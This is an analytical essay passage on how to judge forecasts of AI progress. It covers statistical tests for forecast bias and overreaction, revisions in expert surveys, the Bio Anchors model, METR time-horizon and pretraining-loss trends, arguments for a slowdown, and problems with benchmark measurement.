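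If the errors follow a bell curve, forecasters with no bias would get an average at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 36% of the time. The 95% range for the underlying bias runs from −13 to +26 points, so the survey is compatible with no bias, a large tendency to underestimate progress, or a moderate tendency to overestimate it. The result also depends heavily on Cybench, and the average error falls to 2.1 points without it. If future errors had the same average and spread, it would take about sixteen independent questions to establish a bias.

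The four benchmarks give less evidence than four independent questions would. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath correlate strongly with their scores on the survey's other benchmarks, perhaps because all of them reflect one general ability. If that ability grows faster than forecasters expected, several scores will beat their forecasts at once. When every pair of forecast errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of n errors is as informative as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the four benchmarks count as 1.6 independent ones.

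Correlated errors also lie closer together than independent ones, so their spread makes the average look more precise than it is. Correcting for this as well raises the standard error from 6.0 to about 13.5 points. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the true figure from one year's results.

A small average error can also hide mistakes. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but Epoch AI found that forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30% too low, while those made afterwards were about 10% too high. Epoch AI thinks the later group reacted slightly too strongly to o3. Part of their error may come from the measurement, because the survey took its starting point from OpenAI's own tests, which gave o3 about 25%, and its outcome from Epoch AI's tests, which gave o3 at most 18.7%.

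Forecasters can also be overconfident without consistently guessing too high or too low. Some respondents gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On each of the four benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, which is close to the expected 80%. For AI companies' revenue, only 58% did. But the 111 people who gave a revenue range were all forecasting the same number, so their misses are not independent evidence of overconfidence.

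### Whether past revisions predict later ones

Nobody can calculate an average error for forecasts of human-level AI, because the outcome isn't known yet. But a series of forecasts of the same event can reveal a bias before the event happens. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. Efficient forecasters would already have used anything in their last revision that helped predict the next one, so successive revisions should be uncorrelated.

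To test this, write rₜ for the revision at time t and estimate a and b in

rₜ₊₁ = a + b · rₜ + chance.

If forecasts are efficient, a and b are both zero. A positive b means that forecasters react too slowly, and a negative b means that they tend to take back part of each revision. Suppose b is 0.5 and a forecaster has just raised a forecast by 4 points. On average they will raise it by another 2 points, then 1, then half a point, and so on, bringing the total to 8 points, which they should have added all at once.

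When Nordhaus applied such tests to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, 50 of 51 showed a positive correlation. Nordhaus and Durlauf had also studied about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (1984), and found that economic forecasters absorbed news slowly. The pattern suggested that forecasters disliked large, sudden changes, which might look inconsistent, and perhaps that they followed one another.

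Efficient estimates can still need large revisions. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) found that early estimates of American economic output were often far from the final figures, but that nobody could have forecast the corrections from what was known when the estimates came out.

Nordhaus's method tests forecasts of a single number, such as next year's growth rate. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) extends it to forecasts that give a probability for every possible result, again using only the revisions. To apply it to AI, forecasters would still have to answer the same question many times, but most surveys have asked them only once or twice.

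### Whether beliefs move more than they should

Some forecasters have the opposite fault and keep changing their minds without becoming any more certain. Augenblick and Rabin developed a test for this. They measure the movement of a probability p as the sum of its squared changes,

m = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … ,

and its uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a coherent forecaster, the average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty.

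Suppose somebody forecasts the chance that two fair coins will both land heads, and sees them tossed one after the other.

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and always ends at zero. The movement and the fall in uncertainty differ in each case but are equal on average.

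To see why, take a single revision from p to q. Its movement minus its fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A coherent forecaster expects q to equal p on average, so the expected difference is zero. For the person who says 20% but expects to say 35%, the expected difference is (−0.6) × (−0.15), or 0.09, so the test would eventually detect the bias. If someone says 50% but expects to say 65%, the test would miss it, because 2p − 1 is zero. The test detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%, but misses some other predictable revisions.

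Measuring movement can sometimes expose a fault in a single series of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a coherent forecaster who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer has less than a 5% chance of a total movement (the sum of the squared changes in probability) above 2.07. Thirteen swings between 30% and 70% would exceed that. There is no similar limit for too little movement, as the politician's steady rise shows, so one smooth series can't prove that a forecaster reacted too slowly.

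Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty warranted. In large sports betting markets, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal.

Nordhaus's economists changed their forecasts too slowly, whereas these forecasters changed theirs too much. One possible reason is that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An AI forecaster might therefore make too much of one striking demonstration and too little of a large jump in measured ability, so nobody can assume whether AI forecasters overreact or underreact.

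*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies both kinds of test to language models, explains how careless answers can distort them. If someone accidentally reports too high a probability this year, this year's revision will be too large and next year's too small. Revisions then seem to reverse themselves, which can hide a slow reaction to news. Such errors also add to movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the 20% excess movement they found, because reports of a 50% belief would have to be scattered across a range nearly 50 points wide.

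### Long-range forecasts of human-level AI

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers several times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and has separately asked when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the years by which the researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of each.

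| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for every task moved one year earlier, while the date for every occupation moved 28 years later. By 2023, the task date had moved another 13 years earlier and the occupation date had moved 48 years earlier. People often cite the task revisions as evidence that researchers keep underestimating AI, but the first occupation revision went the other way. Someone who extrapolated from the previous revision in 2022 would have predicted the wrong direction for occupations and far too small a change for tasks. Two revisions per question are too few to estimate Nordhaus's b.

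Shorter-range forecasts also moved in both directions. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecasts moved earlier for 21 of 32 specific tasks and later for 11. But for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues traced back to 2016, the forecasts had moved later.

The tiny change between 2016 and 2022 also understates how much researchers' views had shifted. If a forecaster in 2016 had thought human-level AI had the same chance of arriving each year until it arrived, and had put the median arrival date at 2061, six years without it would have moved the median to 2067. To give a median of 2060 instead, the forecaster would have needed enough evidence of faster progress to bring the date forward by seven years.

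The 13-year change came after the release of ChatGPT, which the researchers surveyed in 2022 had not expected. A large revision after unexpected news does not break the rule. To show that the researchers were biased, a critic would need to show that the evidence they had in 2022 gave them good reason to expect such progress.

The rule also applies to one forecaster's successive probabilities, but each survey had mostly different respondents. In 2022, Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and in 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal. The added venues probably explain little of the change, because the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the whole sample. But only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers who took their first degree in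 Asia were less likely than others to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level AI sooner. A change in who answers can therefore shift the combined date even if nobody changes their mind.

Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put human-level AI 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the change in the forecast since the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues used both wordings in both surveys, so the wording can't easily explain the change, but neither survey's date is a precise record of what researchers believed.

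The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel provides a cleaner comparison, because the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered one question in both 2025 and 2026. They rated how important AI would be to society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over about nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

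About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. That is roughly 40 people against 29, and a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five if large moves in either direction were equally likely. When two levels are almost tied, a small change of opinion can switch someone's top choice, so the change seems larger if we look only at each person's most likely level. By that measure, the share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

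An expected level, unlike a median date, should follow the rule, so no panel member should have expected their own forecast to rise. But a single rise can't show that they could have predicted it. The panel members all heard much the same news about AI during those months, so their 264 revisions are closer to one shared surprise. The superforecasters also moved towards the experts, perhaps because they were catching up with evidence the experts had already used, or because they were following the majority. The Institute could begin to test this by asking the same people again and checking whether those who raised their forecasts in 2026 raise them further.

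### Tracing a revision to one input

A forecast built from explicit assumptions is easier to diagnose, because people can check each assumption separately. In 2020, Cotra published Bio Anchors, a model that estimated when companies could afford enough computing power to train a human-level AI. It combined growth in computing power with algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result with less of it. Its central estimate for AGI was in the 2050s.

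*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these assumptions with later measurements, drawing on an analysis by John Crox. The model predicted the growth in spending and the fall in computing prices fairly well. Its main error was the assumption that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the later estimate was about 200%. It also did not include the effect of longer training runs. As a result, it predicted that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, when the actual growth was 10.7-fold.

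A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year takes 12/log₁₀(g) years to grow a trillion-fold, which is roughly the range the model had to cover.

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years to grow a trillion-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| All corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

This simplified calculation assumes constant growth, but it shows how one wrong input can account for most of the error. Tom Davidson had updated the model in 2023 to include AI that speeds up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, the result was 2030.

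Whether Cotra's error about algorithmic progress was bias or bad luck depends on what she could have known in 2020. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match an older program had halved every 16 months, a 68% improvement in efficiency each year. An older study of other fields suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months, or improvements of 26% to 90% a year. She chose an annual rate near the bottom of this range because she thought progress would be slower on a broader task without a clear benchmark.

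Readers could have challenged that choice at the time, and Cotra invited them to. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other. But even the fastest rate in the older study was less than half of 200%. Researchers only later showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, such as the old image recognition test. Much of the error therefore arose because this evidence did not yet exist.

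The model's narrow range is easier to criticise. It gave less than a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive as early as the typical forecaster had come to expect by 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, objected that the model treated core inputs as fixed values when it should have allowed for a range. A wide range for algorithmic progress would have raised the probability of early dates, even if nobody knew that progress would be fast. Since AGI has not arrived, we cannot yet measure how far off the model's date was, or in which direction, and 2030 is only the output of another model.

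### Which errors people notice

Examples of forecasters underestimating AI progress are easy to find, but collecting them is the wrong way to estimate how often forecasters underestimate it. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the forecast was probably much too low.

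An AI success makes news, but a missed milestone is easy to overlook because nothing happens on the predicted date. Few people noticed that AI took longer than predicted to beat the best human players at Angry Birds. Suppose forecasters underestimate progress 50 times and overestimate it 50 times, and people remember 40 of the underestimates but only 10 of the overestimates. Then 80% of the errors they remember will be underestimates, even though the forecasters had no bias.

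Studying only the milestones AI has reached produces the same effect, even if nobody forgets anything. If an event happens, its outcome counts as 100%, so any forecast below 100% comes out too low. When both coins in the example land heads, the probability always rises from 25% to 50% to 100%. Someone who studied only those cases would conclude that a perfect forecaster had been too pessimistic every time.

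Selection also affects who makes the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of experts may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Selection matters even more when comparing surveys. In 2023, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median date of 2047 for human-level AI. About a year later, AI Digest's respondents gave a median of 2030 for nearly the same definition. In 2026, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050 for a different definition of AGI, assuming it arrives this century. These medians come from three different groups, so the shift to 17 years earlier and then 20 years later may not mean that experts changed their minds.

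## What past revisions allow a forecaster to predict

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each impressed many people at release and looked weak a few years later. It is reasonable to expect the same of today's best models if models keep improving. If companies released nothing better than Claude Fable 5.2, people might still find more faults in it over time, but they would have no stronger model to compare it with.

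The repeated fall in opinions of old models is only weak evidence for fast progress, because slow progress would have lowered those opinions too. Suppose an observer thinks a leading model has a 99% chance of looking weak after four years if progress is fast, and a 90% chance if it is slow. Each model that comes to look weak then multiplies the odds of fast progress by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. If the observer starts at 50%, three such models raise the probability of fast progress only to 57%, even if they count as independent evidence.

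Forecasters also can't learn much about where progress will stop from people's falling opinions of older models. Suppose each new model closes half the remaining distance to a ceiling of 100, so that successive models score 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75. Each model makes the last look worse, and a forecaster who relies on the argument from experience is right every time. The fifth model will reach a milestone that requires a score of 95, but no model will ever reach one that requires 101. Someone who knew only that people had lost respect for each old model could not tell which milestone was reachable, or when a model would reach it. A forecaster needs measurements, and some idea of what drives them, to predict that.

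### The case for extrapolating

Several measurements have risen steadily for years. On the joint scale that Ho and colleagues built from dozens of benchmarks, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend to October 2028 gives a capability of about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues translate this into a time horizon of about 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it doesn't account for what has caused the growth.

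Time horizons have recently grown faster than their long-run trend. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, which is a 3.3-fold rise each year. It noted at the time that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. *METR Time Horizons* reports that an update with more models confirmed the speedup and put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. This is better evidence than a trend somebody spots afterwards, because METR raised the possibility before most of the supporting models existed.

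The estimated pace of progress also changes little when uncertainty in the individual estimates is taken into account. METR treats the time a task takes a human as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts or an educated guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for that uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

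The most striking recent evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word or word fragment that actually comes next at position i, its loss over N positions is

L = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A model that always gave the right continuation a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 80% would have a loss of 0.22.

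In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right continuation grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has grown by about 17% a year since.

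Forecasters have good reasons not to project that pace forward. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the set of unseen code is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss. Mowshowitz himself doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

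A more serious objection is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. About four years at the old pace and nine months at the new one add up to a fall of roughly 0.2, or a little over 0.04 a year on average, which is only about twice the old pace. If the catch-up explanation is right, that average is a better guide to the future than the recent slope.

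Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR found no matching acceleration in two broad indexes of what finished models can do, Epoch's and its own. Three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so their test scores can improve while their loss barely changes. The acceleration in loss is uncertain, ranging from four to ten times the old pace depending on how METR fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

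The loss data give a direct reason to distrust falling opinions of older models as a measure of progress. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over those years GPT-4 went from "magic" to "the dumbest model", because reasoning models and better post-training more than made up for the lack of progress in pretraining, a main source of improvement. Nobody could have told from GPT-4's falling reputation whether the newer models were better because of pretraining or because of these other methods.

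The best argument for continued fast progress is that AI now helps to produce it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI labour has already made AI research about twice as fast. Some economists had expected that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent such a speedup, and Davidson thinks the result rules out the strongest versions of their view. A shortage could still slow research later, when AI supplies so much labour that experiments become the main constraint.

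### The case for a slowdown

A series of separate, temporary gains can produce a trend that looks smooth. In a 2025 comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum user argued that companies were rapidly increasing the computing power used for reinforcement learning until it matched that used for pretraining. The user expected the extra growth to end at that point, having brought the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

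In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist found some support for this idea in Epoch's index. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's pace was roughly constant before and after its speedup. This looks more like two companies adopting the same technique at different times than like growth that keeps accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found no acceleration in one of its four measures. That test gives models five attempts to write a program without outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

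Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned the idea into a forecast. In February 2026, they argued that METR's data fit a levelling curve as well as they fit exponential growth. They took the 15 models that had led the field when METR tested them, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date and σ is the S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Early on, such a curve is almost identical to an exponential. It is steepest at its inflection point, where it has reached half of its ceiling γ, and then flattens. METR had placed the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues got 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

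The two teams got such different answers partly because they measured errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the early models have almost no effect on their curve. An estimate of GPT-3's nine-second horizon that is a hundred times too high is off by about 15 minutes, as is an estimate of GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes that is off by 11%. Their curve therefore mainly describes the last few models. It fits these much better than METR's line does, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve only on the data they fitted it to.

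Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which multiplies an AI system's ability from basic training by a boost from reasoning. Each part follows its own S-shaped curve. While both are in their early stage, their growth rates add up. When one levels off, growth continues at the other's rate, and when both have levelled off, it stops. They estimated that basic ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so on 6 June 2026. This model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026, after which the exponential keeps climbing and the second model's forecast flattens.

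Later results count heavily against the first curve. Its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection in June 2025, and it must have been lower then than at GPT-5's release two months later. If it passes close to GPT-5's measured horizon, its ceiling cannot be much above twice that horizon, or four and a half hours. According to AXRP's *47* (2026), a January 2026 podcast episode, METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data Ge and colleagues used, at 4 hours 50 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed with about 12 hours.

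The second model is harder to judge, because the gradual flattening it predicts would have begun only a few months ago. There is no sign of it so far. In November, more than four months after the two forecasts diverged, Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement. METR's original exponential, starting from GPT-5 and doubling every seven months, would have reached about ten hours by then. The reported figure of about a working week is well above that, though it comes from a newer set of tasks and may not be comparable.

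Ge and colleagues could reply that they predicted a plateau only if there was no new breakthrough. The loss data fit part of their account, since basic training appears to have stalled while reasoning drove further progress. Basic training then started to improve again in 2026. If that improvement counts as the missing breakthrough, their model is still consistent with the data, but by that standard it would be consistent with almost any continued growth. To make the condition testable, the model's defenders would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how often they expect one.

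### Agreement about today's models

People can agree about what AI can do now and still expect very different futures. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees mostly the same questions. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, the two groups had similar views of AI's present abilities.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the public and 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of American workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with more than half of the staff. When the researchers entered each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for American growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff.

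The two groups didn't fully agree about the present. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said they finish tasks suited to it in a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. So the groups had different experiences of AI, even where they described its abilities similarly. Anthropic's employees may know more about models in development, and people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to work there. Although the survey can't settle which group is right about 2030, it shows that someone's opinion of today's models isn't enough to predict what they expect from later ones.

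### Separating better models from harsher judges

Saved answers and repeated ratings are much more useful to a forecaster than the memory of having changed one's mind. Anyone who saved GPT-3's answers in 2020 can reread them and check what they admired. If someone else mixes those answers with newer models' answers and hides which model wrote each, a judge can compare the models without being influenced by their reputations. If people keep rating the same unchanged models alongside new ones, a researcher can estimate how far the judges' standards have moved and correct for it.

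Chen and colleagues did this on Chatbot Arena. They took each frozen model's rejections and subtracted the monthly changes on pairs that did not include that model. The invented figures below show the calculation for one model.

| Share of "both are bad" votes | January | June | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs that include the model | 15% | 22% | +7 |
| Other frozen pairs | 18% | 24% | +6 |
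| The model's pairs after correction | 15% | 16% | +1 |

The correction is estimated without the model's own votes, so it would not remove a decline that affected this model alone. In the real data, the correction cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, so about 86% of the rise was common to the other models. After it, three models still showed a clear rise and one showed a clear fall. If a rise remained after the correction, the company would have reason to check whether something had gone wrong with its model.

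The same idea can reveal progress that the raw verdicts don't show. In August 2024, voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of all Arena contests, about as often as in May 2023. But on the same frozen pairs, rejections had risen by 17.8 points. Subtracting that rise gives an estimate of how voters would have judged the August 2024 contests by their May 2023 standards: they would have rejected both answers only about 3% of the time, though the margin of error allows anything up to about 8%. The estimate assumes that verdicts became equally harsh for all models, and Chen and colleagues did find a similar rise for the strongest and weakest pairs. Subtraction will eventually stop working, because a share can't fall below zero.

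The correction removes whatever affects all models at once, including harder questions from users. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter method of having people repeatedly judge the same saved answers to the same requests. They also warn against discarding the uncorrected figures. If people now need more from AI, a lower rating accurately reflects that an old model no longer meets their needs.

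These methods measure past progress. To find out who can predict future progress, people have to record probabilities for events with a date and a clear criterion. "There is a 70% chance that a model will pass this test by the end of 2028" can be scored, but "This model will look weak by 2028" is too vague. A common score is (p − x)², where p is the probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

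The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If they exaggerate and say 100%, they expect 0.30, and if they hedge and say 50%, they expect 0.25. Over many questions, such scores can distinguish forecasters who understand the pace of progress from those who are merely enthusiastic.

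### Changed tests and repeated sources

Even careful forecasters depend on measurements that other people make and sometimes revise. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, August 2026) describes an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data. Costa collected records on 62 models and concluded that the records could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions.

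One obstacle was missing data. A forecaster might want to relate a model's abilities to the computing power used to train it, but only seven of the 62 models had both a published estimate of that power and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 models with published weights had a time horizon, and none of the closed models from 2026 had an estimate of computing power. The data are therefore most incomplete for the newest leading models, which matter most to a forecast.

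Revising a test can also change the measured rate of progress. Seven models had time horizons from both the original version of METR's tests and version 1.1. Costa found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a trend that doubled every seven months on the old version would double about every 5.8 months on the new one, even though the models were the same. The doubling time would have stayed the same if the new version had changed every horizon by the same factor.

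This can explain only part of the apparent acceleration. Converted to the old version in the same way, the recent doubling time of 3.5 months becomes 4.2 months, still much shorter than seven. If the conversion also matches the two estimates for GPT-4, 5.4 and 3.5 minutes, the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 become about seven and a half, still far above the levelling curve's ceiling. Both conversions are rough. With only seven models, the true conversion factor could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models.

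The record also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Of the 71 measurements Costa counted, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time horizon work, so a mistake in METR's tasks or methods could affect all 52 at once. Squaring each source's share of the total and adding the squares gives 0.542, of which METR contributes 0.536. Dividing 1 by 0.542 gives 1.85, which means the record is slightly more concentrated than if two sources had each supplied half of it. This figure applies only to Costa's collection, not to all research on AI progress, because Costa chose the 62 models partly for this analysis.

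Costa recommends that anyone who publishes a dated forecast name the exact version of the test, the tools and budget the model may use, and any overlap between sources. They should also decide in advance how to score the forecast if the test changes. The panel that forecast the longest 80% time horizon of 2026 already needs such a rule, because METR added longer tasks that November.
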